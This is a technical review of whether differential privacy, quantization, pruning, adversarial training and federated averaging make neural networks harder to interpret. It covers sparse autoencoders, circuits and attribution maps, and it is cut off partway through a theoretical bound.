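# Do Privacy, Pruning and Noise-Based Training Make Models Harder to Interpret?

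## What it means for a model to be harder to interpret

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by relating the numbers inside it to things people can name and check. Developers change those numbers for other reasons. They add noise during training to protect the privacy of people in the data, train on adversarial inputs so the model resists attack, round or delete weights so it needs less memory and compute, and fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests. These changes may also affect how well interpretability tools work.

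In practice, the problem arises when a model changes after it has been analysed. One team finds internal signals that accompany some behaviour in a language model, and perhaps builds a monitor on them. Another team then compresses the model, checks that it still performs well, and releases it. Users then run a model that nobody has analysed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested a case of this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Rounding the model's weights to seven bits lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.65%, so the rounded model looked slightly better than the original on the usual check. Yet 18.7% of the tracked internal features no longer closely followed their old pattern of activity.

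Duan kept the measuring tool fixed throughout, so the result bears on whether old findings carry over to the rounded model. It doesn't show whether someone starting from scratch would find that model any harder to understand.

### Features and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for a given input. Much interpretability work assumes that a network represents *features*, which are properties of the input such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a famous person in text, and that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they say they have no single definition of a feature that they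 are confident in.

If a layer had at least as many dimensions as features, every feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and each could be read without interference from the rest. But useful features probably far outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that training can fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which they call *superposition*. This works when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because sparse features seldom occur together.

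The best way to arrange three equally important features in two dimensions is as an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for feature 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature 3. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5, so when one feature is present, the readings for the other two are −0.5 when they should be zero. The network then applies a ReLU, which removes this interference by replacing negative numbers with zero.

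| Features present | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each comes through at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and nothing comes through. A network loses little by storing its features this way if its inputs rarely contain more than one of them.

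Superposition creates a different problem for an analyst. If the first coordinate is a neuron, its activation rises by 1 when feature 1 is present and falls by 0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to three unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single feature *monosemantic*. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can arise without it. Two features at right angles to each other, both at 45 degrees to the axes, do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. An intervention can therefore make neurons more polysemantic without making the model store more features than it has dimensions.

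### The tools and their blind spots

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two aims of these tools. One is to explain why a model made a particular decision. The other, known as mechanistic interpretability, is to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems.

*Attribution maps* serve the first aim by scoring how much each pixel or word of an input contributed to the output. A map covers one input at a time and doesn't show the steps between input and output, so two models can have the same map even if they compute their outputs quite differently.

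A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe can also fail when the information is present, if it is in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

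Probes also require the analyst to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions (12,288 entries for 768 dimensions would be typical for a small model), and training rewards accurate reconstruction while penalising or capping the number of entries in use at once. If the entries match the model's own features, the SAE has undone the superposition, but accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a match. For example, an entry that seems to represent words beginning with S may not activate on particular S-words because a more specific entry has absorbed them. Readable labels are also weak evidence of a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov,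 Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs fitted to transformers with random, untrained weights still yielded plausible explanations.

Researchers test what a model depends on by intervening on its components. In *ablation*, they set a component's output to zero, or replace it with an average or a value from another input, and check what the model does worse. Removing any component is likely to reduce performance somewhat, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. Ablation can also make an important component seem unimportant, because the remaining components may compensate for its loss (*self-repair*).

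Ablation and related methods lead up to *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, and its *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces what the full model does. One common task asks a model to finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The analyst measures how far the model favours "Mary" over "John" on the real prompt, then on a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, then on the real prompt with everything outside the circuit held at its corrupted values. Faithfulness is

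F = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted).

If the full model scores 4, the corrupted run −4 and the circuit 3.2, then the circuit's faithfulness is F = 7.2 / 8 = 0.9. A small circuit with high faithfulness is about the closest the field has to a compact explanation, but it explains only one behaviour on one set of prompts.

### Fresh analysis and transfer of findings

"Harder to interpret" can mean two things, depending on how an analyst tests the altered model. In *fresh analysis*, the analyst trains new probes and SAEs on the altered model, searches for circuits again, and checks whether the results are worse than for the original. In *transfer of findings*, the analyst checks whether the probes, labels and circuits from the original model still hold for the altered one.

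The triangle example shows how much the answers can differ. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some parts of a network, such as the word embeddings, no axis is special. Anyone can multiply the activations there by an invertible matrix, multiply the following weights by its inverse, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. If the matrix rotates the activations by 120 degrees, feature 1 moves to where feature 2 was, feature 2 to where feature 3 was, and feature 3 to where feature 1 was. Someone who analyses this model afresh finds the same triangle with the same interference, as easy to read as before. But every old probe now detects the wrong feature. The old SAE still reconstructs the activations as accurately as before, so its error does not show that all three labels are now wrong.

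Conversely, a retrained model might keep every old feature in place and add thousands of new ones in unused directions. The old probes would still work, but a complete new analysis would take much more effort.

Real cases tend to combine an outdated tool with a real loss of interpretability. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tracks how SAEs are affected when successive generations of a model are trained on text that earlier generations produced. In a Gemma model, concepts that a few SAE entries had captured became harder to find with the old SAE. This was clearest in the middle layer, where the damage grew from one generation to the next. Fine-tuning the SAE on the changed model removed much of the damage. In a model from Pythia, a family of small open research models, a loss remained after the same fine-tuning. Both models would have looked harder to interpret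 if measured only with the old SAE, but much of the apparent change in Gemma would have come from the outdated SAE.

Some researchers deliberately keep the interpretability tool fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this because a fixed SAE cannot adapt to the fine-tuned model, so any change in its output must come from the model. This is a sound way to measure how far a model has drifted, but not how hard it is to interpret. It is better to test both the old SAE and one trained on the changed model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) did this for two pruned language models in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, and found that the old SAE did nearly as well as one trained from scratch on the pruned model.

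### Counting effective features

Fresh analyses need some common measure of how crowded a model's activations are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose one that starts from an SAE. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry activates over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives each entry i a share pᵢ. The shares sum to 1, and the number of *effective features* is the exponential of their entropy:

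F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

(This F is a count, unrelated to the faithfulness score above.) Four features with equal shares of 0.25 have H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so F = 4. If one feature takes 0.7 of the activity and three others take 0.1 each, then H ≈ 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 ≈ 0.940 and F ≈ 2.56. All four features are still present, but the three weak ones count for less. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons N and interpret the result, ψ = F/N, as the degree of superposition, where 1 is the limit for storage without interference and any higher value means features must overlap. Three equally used features in two neurons, as in the triangle, give ψ = 1.5.

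To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy networks, each compressing 20 features into 5 neurons. SAE-based estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the networks' weights. Outside toy networks, the feature count depends on the SAE's settings. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the SAE was splitting single features into fragments. The researchers recommend comparing models measured with identical settings and not treating the number as a literal count.

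The measure can also miss superposition. If the four features in the worked example, with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, are put into three neurons, at least some of their directions must overlap, because four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions. Yet ψ = 2.56 / 3 ≈ 0.85, which should mean no superposition. The measure tracks how evenly a model spreads its activity over features, which is related to how many features share a dimension but is not the same quantity. A lower feature count does not make a model easier to read either. Dropout lowers the count but, on the usual account, spreads each feature over more neurons, and adversarial training can raise or lower the count.

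### What a fair comparison needs

A model that has become worse at a task may look simpler just because it does less, so the altered and unaltered models should perform about equally well on whatever the analyst is explaining. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) is a good example. Elimadi started with GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, and trained it further on the same billion tokens of text in the same order, once normally and once adversarially. Both versions got at least 99.4% of the name-completion prompts right. On a second task, completing a span of years with a later date, the adversarially trained model scored 0.442 and the normally trained one scored 0.671. The adversarially trained model also used fewer SAE features on this task, but Elimadi did not treat that as independent evidence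 because the model's worse performance could explain it.

The same experiment shows why any claim about circuit size has to state the required faithfulness. At 70% faithfulness the normally trained model needed fewer connections, 512 against 1,000, but at 95% it needed more, 16,000 against 2,000. Elimadi reasonably regards a subset below 85% as too inaccurate to count as a circuit, but someone who reported only the 70% result would have reached the opposite conclusion.

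The comparison also needs a baseline for ordinary variation. Training usually starts from random weights, and two runs that differ only in the random seed end up with different internals. In the triangle example, the triangle could point in any direction. A probe fitted to one run will therefore often fail on the other, even without any intervention. So when an intervention acts throughout training, as private training and dropout do, the gap between the altered and ordinary models should be compared with the gap between two ordinary models trained from different seeds. Rounding or pruning a finished model is simpler to assess, because the result can be compared directly with the original. Duan ran the unrounded model through the whole procedure twice and got a correlation of 1.0000, so the procedure itself adds no variation.

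Elimadi's controls roughly indicate the size of this background variation in circuits. The two normally trained models, which differed in their training text, needed 16,000 and 8,000 connections for 95% faithfulness, so the effect of an intervention that only halved a circuit would be hard to distinguish from this variation. The adversarially trained models needed 2,000 on both corpora, which is a clearer difference. However, all these models started from one pretrained checkpoint, so comparing them does not show how much circuits vary between pretraining runs.

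Even on a single unaltered model, interpretability tools can give different results from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired up the entries of the two dictionaries and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The shared portion was 42% for Pythia 160M and only 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the biggest model they tested. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of entries still appeared in only one SAE. Many of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity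 of just 0.10.

If a researcher trains one SAE on the original model and another on the altered version, and finds that 40% of the features match, the mismatch in the rest may come entirely from differences between SAE training runs rather than from changes in the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues report less discouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. (They matched only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and used a smaller model and dictionary than the Llama experiment.) Most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. The stable features contributed most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction, while the unstable ones responded mainly to rare surface patterns such as word fragments. The unstable directions also lay in much the same subspace from run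 to run, as if each SAE had chosen different axes within it. It is therefore safer to compare subspaces, or totals such as reconstruction error over several seeds, than individual features.

More training data helps with this, but a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE has had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. If the SAE for the altered model gets less data than the SAE for the original, that alone will make their features differ.

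Circuits have a similar problem, which researchers can examine exhaustively in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then checked every possible sub-network. Many reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single sub-network often allowed several incompatible interpretations of which logical steps its neurons performed. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so the extent of the ambiguity there is unknown.

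Li and Subramani compared two automated ways of finding circuits on several language models and six tasks. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons common to at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An altered model may therefore have changed very little even if its circuit shares few components with the original's, especially if the two circuits came from different methods. It is better to use one method on both models and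 compare the sizes of their circuits at a fixed faithfulness.

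## Private training and attribution maps

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record uses the model's response to it to infer whether the record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that explanations can make these attacks more effective because they reveal how the model reacts to each part of an input. Private training adds noise while the model trains, which limits what an attacker can learn. That noise may also end up in the model's attribution maps, and several groups have tested for this.

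### How private training works

*Differential privacy* (DP) is a property of a training procedure rather than of a single model. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In private training, adding or removing one person's record can make the trained model at most e^ε times as likely to fall in any given set of models, apart from a small allowance δ. A common choice for δ is one divided by the number of training records.

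Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training data can guess correctly at most a fraction e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and over 99% at ε = 5. These are worst-case limits, and known attacks fall well short of them. The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the private model, so its attribution maps leak nothing further about the training data.

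The standard private training algorithm is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. It works with gradients, which are lists of numbers, one per weight, that give the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every training example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
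3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length (norm) C by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update the weights with the result, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which determines the final ε.

Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what influence remains. If C = 1, clipping shortens a gradient of norm 5 to norm 1 without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of norm 0.5 unchanged. The average gradient can still change direction. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (0, 0.5) average to (2.5, 0.25), which is about 6 degrees from the first axis. After clipping, they average to (0.5, 0.25), which is about 27 degrees from it. Examples with large gradients, which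 are often the unusual ones, lose the most influence.

The noise can be much larger than the signal. With a batch of 100, a noise multiplier of 1 and a million weights, the average of the clipped gradients has norm at most 1. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1/100 = 0.01 per coordinate, so its norm is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. With 100 million weights it would be about 100, so the noise grows with the size of the model. Training still works because the noise has no preferred direction. Its component along the signal is only about 0.01 per step, and it partly cancels over successive steps while the signal adds up. The rest of the noise moves the weights in all the other directions.

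In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested clipping and noise separately on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, using the settings for ε = 1. With noise alone, the network reached the same final accuracy as with ordinary training. Clipping alone reduced accuracy considerably, and combining the two reduced it most. According to the researchers, when noise pushes a model off course, its gradients normally grow and bring it back, but clipping prevents this correction. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether clipping or noise makes attribution maps worse.

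They also trained pairs of models from the same partly trained starting point. Two ordinary runs usually ended in the same low-loss region of weight space, but two private runs almost never did. Private training may therefore make models differ more between runs, which matters for any comparison of their maps.

### Noisier and less faithful maps

The two main families of attribution methods are gradient-based and perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. The simplest, Saliency, scores each pixel by the size of that derivative. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Grad-CAM uses derivatives at a late layer to produce a coarse heat map. Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of the image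 at a time and records how far the model's score falls.

In an early case study, *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability*, Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell cats from dogs at several values of ε. They then multiplied each image by its Grad-CAM map to keep mainly the regions the map marks as important. If the map is good, the model's score should hardly fall. For a VGG-16 network, the average drop was 2.05% after ordinary training, 5.81% at ε = 10 and 13.29% at ε = 0.5. But test accuracy also fell as privacy tightened, by almost 25% between ε = 5 and ε = 1, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

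Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger comparison in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*. They trained each of 32 dataset-network pairings in four ways, producing 128 models: normally, with differential privacy, with federated averaging (which trains on data that stay with their owners), and with both. The 11 datasets, six of images and five of time series, included skin lesions, scanned documents and heart recordings. They then applied nine attribution methods to up to 1,000 test examples per dataset.

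*Continuity*, the total change between neighbouring scores, served as a stand-in for how easily people can read a map. The scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 have a total change of 2, while the same scores reordered as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 have a total of 4. Lower totals mean smoother maps. Differentially private models had rougher maps than the others in every domain, and the only clear exception was one network for documents. On synthetic images with everything relevant in the centre, private training spread the average map into irrelevant areas.

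A smooth map can still be wrong, so Saifullah and colleagues also used four measures of fidelity.

| Measure | Procedure | Result for DP without federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Remove patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and compare how fast confidence falls | Almost always last; about level with ordinary training for one time-series network |
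| Infidelity | Perturb the input and compare the change in output with the change that the map implies | Worst overall, but dependent on network and domain |
| Sensitivity | Add slight noise to the input and record the largest change in the map | Usually worse, but better for ConvNeXt networks on most image domains |
| Ground truth concordance | On synthetic images, find how much of the highlighted area lies on the shapes that define the class | Clearly worse |

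Saifullah and colleagues report these results as average ranks, which show how consistently private training did worse but not by how much. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites the experiment as finding a severe deterioration in fidelity, but ranks cannot show severity. Saifullah and colleagues conclude only that differential privacy lowers fidelity on average.

Maps from Occlusion and KernelSHAP, both perturbation-based methods, lost much less smoothness under private training than most gradient-based maps. Saifullah and colleagues recommend perturbation-based methods for applications that need both privacy and explanations. Some of this advantage follows almost automatically from scoring whole patches, because noise within a patch tends to cancel out. The comparison between methods also used only continuity. Occlusion maps often changed considerably under private training,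 and their smoothness is not evidence that they stayed faithful.

### How much of this is lost accuracy

A model that has learned its task badly is likely to have worse maps, whatever the cause. Saifullah and colleagues tuned their private models to match the ordinary ones as closely as possible, but large gaps in accuracy remained. The test accuracies below are for ResNet-50, the network they used on both images and time series, with ε in brackets.

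| Dataset | Ordinary | DP | Federated | Federated with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly (synthetic time series) | 98.7% | 97.0% (5.0) | 98.6% | 97.4% (5.0) |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 87.3% | 59.0% (5.0) | 88.0% | 61.8% (35.9) |
| RAF (facial expressions) | 81.9% | 67.4% (5.0) | 80.8% | 64.4% (13.2) |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 86.1% | 71.1% (4.7) | 82.2% | 70.9% (8.1) |
| SCDB (synthetic images) | 90.2% | 86.2% (4.6) | 92.2% | 85.1% (60.0) |

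On Wafer, a two-class dataset of sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing, five of the six models trained with some privacy technique scored exactly 89.21%, probably because all five put every input in the larger class. If so, the class they predicted did not depend on the input, and there is nothing for an attribution map to explain.

Lost accuracy cannot explain all the extra noise in the maps. Private training added less noise to the maps on the image datasets Caltech-256 and RAF than on SCDB, even though the three networks lost 13 to 28 points of accuracy on the first two and only 4 to 7 on SCDB. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that noise does the most harm when a task depends on fine detail. Classifying skin lesions depends on small patterns, and the shapes in SCDB are small enough that slight distortions can make one look like another.

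Accuracy is a more serious confounder for the fidelity scores. AOPC measures lost confidence, and a model that starts at 0.95 can lose more than one that starts at 0.60. A less confident private model can therefore score lower even if its map ranks every patch correctly. The formula Saifullah and colleagues used does not correct for this.

Comparing private models with equally inaccurate non-private models can show whether private training affects attributions beyond lowering accuracy. *Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that detect attacks in tables of internet traffic, with ε between 1 and 8. Private training raised faithfulness scores substantially, though less at the strictest setting, whereas the researchers had expected it to lower them. The rise persisted after they corrected for differences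 in starting confidence. When they reduced the accuracy of non-private models to the same level in three different ways, they got most of the same rise. In the non-federated setting, lower accuracy left a small part of the rise unexplained, which they traced to clipping.

So a loss of accuracy can change a faithfulness score a lot, and in this case it raised the score. The higher score did not mean the detector was better, since a map can be faithful to a model that misses nearly every attack. For one rare type of attack, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two parties, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

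It's unclear how far this result carries over to images, where neighbouring pixels form patterns and maps can become visibly grainy. It may not hold for all tabular models either. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (Oliveira, Ferreira and Riker, 2026) reports that differential privacy harmed the explainability of decision trees. Still, the image experiments of Naidu and of Saifullah lack an accuracy-matched control, so their fidelity results are weaker evidence than their results on noise. Poorer learned features could also cause both the lower accuracy and the worse maps. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Chen, 2026) lists such features among the known side effects of DP-SGD, which the next section discusses.

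### Federated averaging

In federated averaging, several data holders, such as hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back for another round. The raw data stays with each holder, but this alone gives no differential privacy guarantee. Each holder can run DP-SGD locally to get one.

Saifullah and colleagues found that federated averaging without DP often produced smoother maps than ordinary training. Federated averaging with DP usually produced smoother maps than DP alone, and the maps were more faithful on several measures. They recommend the combination even when all the data are in one place, since a developer can split the data into chunks. A plausible explanation is that averaging several models should cancel part of the random noise in each.

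But the two kinds of private model often had different privacy budgets. On Caltech-256, ResNet-50 had ε = 5.0 with DP alone and 35.9 with the combination; on SCDB, it had 4.6 and 60.0 (see the accuracy table). A larger ε means less noise for a given dataset and training schedule, so some of the improvement may come from weaker privacy. The comparison is fairer on the Anomaly dataset, where ε was 5.0 for both. The attribution maps for DP alone sometimes highlighted points far from the anomaly, while those for the combination did not. This supports the claim, although the task only requires finding one conspicuous spike.

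Saifullah and colleagues also gave every participant a similar share of the data, which real participants rarely have. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) varied how much the data differed among five participants training a detector of manipulated face videos, without differential privacy. When the participants had similar or moderately different data, Grad-CAM maps were at least as faithful as after centralised training. When the data differed extremely, with participants specialising in one or two kinds of example, the maps became incoherent and, on average, misleading about what drove the output.

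Uneven data also seem to worsen the effect of DP. CERN's *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* describes brain-tumour models trained across standardised research datasets and data from one real hospital. Under strong DP, Grad-CAM maps often became unusable, and both accuracy and explanations suffered most at sites with unusual data. Averaging therefore does not reliably undo the damage, especially at those sites.

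### Different maps on chest X-rays

Another approach is to compare a private model's map with the ordinary model's map for the same image. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2025) does this for networks that classify chest X-rays as tuberculosis, pneumonia or normal. Manna and Sett trained ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-v2, each without privacy and at six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. All the networks started from the same kind of public pretrained weights, which helped the private versions nearly match the accuracy of the originals in almost every case. Lost accuracy is therefore a much less likely explanation for any differences between the maps than it was in the earlier experiments.

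Manna and Sett compared maps only for images on which the private and ordinary models gave the same answer. They first checked how many pixels had opposite signs in the two maps, meaning that the pixel counted as evidence for the answer in one map but not in the other. The figure was over 45% for Integrated Gradients and a related method, Grad-SHAP, when random signs would give about 50%, so they excluded both methods. They used Kendall's tau to measure similarity for Saliency, SmoothGrad (an average of Saliency maps over noisy copies of the image) and the Grad-CAM maps that passed the check. Kendall's tau is the share of pixel pairs that the two maps rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

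The average similarity was at most 0.32 for every network, disease class and ε. At 0.32, the two maps agree on which of two pixels matters more about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity also stayed below about 0.3 in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

For the X-ray images, Manna and Sett report that the private and ordinary models agreed on more than half of their predictions in only about 70% of cases. This is puzzling because two models that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them.

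To find out why the maps differed, they compared the private and ordinary models layer by layer, and found that the two processed images almost identically at first and then diverged. They used a corrected form of centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another. In EfficientNet at ε = 10, the score was 0.94 for the first group of layers, about 0.5 by the third and 0.44 at the end. In the other two networks it fell more gradually, to about 0.6.

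Manna and Sett next looked at the gradient sensitivities that gradient-based maps depend on, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each layer's activations. In almost all layers, a statistical test found no dependence between the private model's sensitivities and the ordinary model's, and they concluded that the two are independent. The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a failure to detect dependence may only mean that a few hundred images are too few for such high-dimensional data. The CIFAR-10 results were also less uniform. For ResNet-34, all layers looked independent at ε = 10, but only the last two or three did at the stricter values of 4 and 7, which is the reverse of what we would expect if privacy noise were responsible.

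Manna and Sett conclude that the usual explanation methods do not work on private models. Their argument depends on the stated assumption that two models with the same architecture and the same answer should reason similarly, and so should have similar maps. But their own layer analysis suggests that the two models reach their answers differently. If one model relies on the edge of a lung and the other on its centre, faithful maps of the two should differ. Manna and Sett did not test how faithful each private map was to its own model, because they consider the existing tests unreliable. Their result shows that an ordinary model's maps cannot replace a private model's, but leaves open whether the private model is harder to explain from its own maps.

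High similarity to the original map doesn't guarantee quality either. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), researchers added privacy noise to the internal weights of a fraud detector made of decision trees. The noise destroyed the model's ability to tell fraud from honest transactions, but seven of its ten most important features were the same as before.

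The X-ray experiment also lacks a baseline. Manna and Sett compare private models with ordinary ones but never two ordinary models with each other, so the similarity of 0.32 doesn't show how much of the difference is due to privacy. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that maps from ordinary models can also differ from each other. They repeatedly fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network Manna and Sett also used, on chest X-rays without private training, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models a map came from. If the maps were interchangeable, it would be right 50% of the time. It was right about 83% of the time for SHAP and 92% for Integrated Gradients, which correspond to consistency scores of 0.33 and 0.17.

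These scores are not comparable with Kendall's tau, since a classifier may be able to distinguish two closely correlated maps. But they show that ordinary retraining changes this network's maps on this kind of image. Saifullah and colleagues found hints of this on the Anomaly dataset, where the maps of models trained with DP alone and with federated DP correlated poorly even with each other.

The amount of noise seems to matter little, which is another reason to doubt that privacy noise explains the whole difference. In EfficientNet, the final layers of the private and ordinary models had a similarity of 0.44 at both ε = 10 and ε = 0.4. All the private models were trained with clipping and for 50 passes through the data, while the ordinary models needed at most 16. Run-to-run variation also affects every comparison. Clipping, longer training or this variation could each produce a difference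 that hardly depends on ε.

However, private runs from a shared starting point were found to diverge more than ordinary runs do, so two ordinary X-ray models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights might have maps with a similarity well above 0.32. Training a few more ordinary models with different seeds would test this.

Manna and Sett propose leaving the model non-private and adding noise to its maps instead. They average each map over small square blocks, add noise to the blocks, and release only the predicted label and the noisy map, which a doctor reviews before the patient sees it. The noisy maps scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on a measure of structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The physician they consulted preferred Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, the two methods that had failed the sign check on private models. With this approach, ε covers only the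 map, so anyone who obtains the model's weights or its full list of predicted probabilities can still attack the training data.

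## Private training and what lies inside the model

The private and ordinary X-ray networks diverged in their later layers, but attribution maps cannot show what the private ones had learned differently. Theory suggests that private training does the most damage to features that are weak or rare in the training data.

### Weak and rare features

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, analysed a two-layer network that classifies images made of two patches. One patch contains a feature that determines the class, such as a car's wheel, and the other contains random background. Training adds privacy noise but, as is common in this kind of theory, does no clipping. Leaving out scaling factors, each neuron's weights are then a sum of four parts:

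weights = starting weights + Γ · feature + Σ Φᵢ · backgroundᵢ + accumulated privacy noise.

Γ measures how well the neuron has learned the feature, and Φᵢ measures how much it has memorised the background of training image i. Even a neuron that has learned its feature well therefore carries some random noise. In such a shallow network, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors, so the noise appears directly in a Saliency map. This may be one cause of the rough maps described in the previous section.

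Whether the network mainly learns the feature or the background depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the feature vector divided by the length of the background vector. Ding and colleagues prove that private training on n images learns the feature if n · SNR^q and n · ε · SNR are both large enough, where q is a constant above 2. Ordinary training needs only the first condition, so they conclude that private training requires stronger features.

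The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion. With q = 3 and 1,000 images, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first condition requires an SNR of about 0.1. The privacy condition requires only 0.001 at ε = 1, and 0.03 at the smallest ε that the assumptions allow, so it adds no further restriction unless the ignored factors are large. The simulations are better evidence. At an SNR of 0.6, private training with ε = 5 or ε = 1 learned the feature about as well as ordinary training did. At ε = 0.2, the model memorised the background about as strongly as it learned the feature, and raising the SNR to 3 fixed this.

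In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen include clipping and give each class a common feature and a rare one. They derive an upper bound on the test loss for examples that contain a given feature. The part of the bound due to privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · R).

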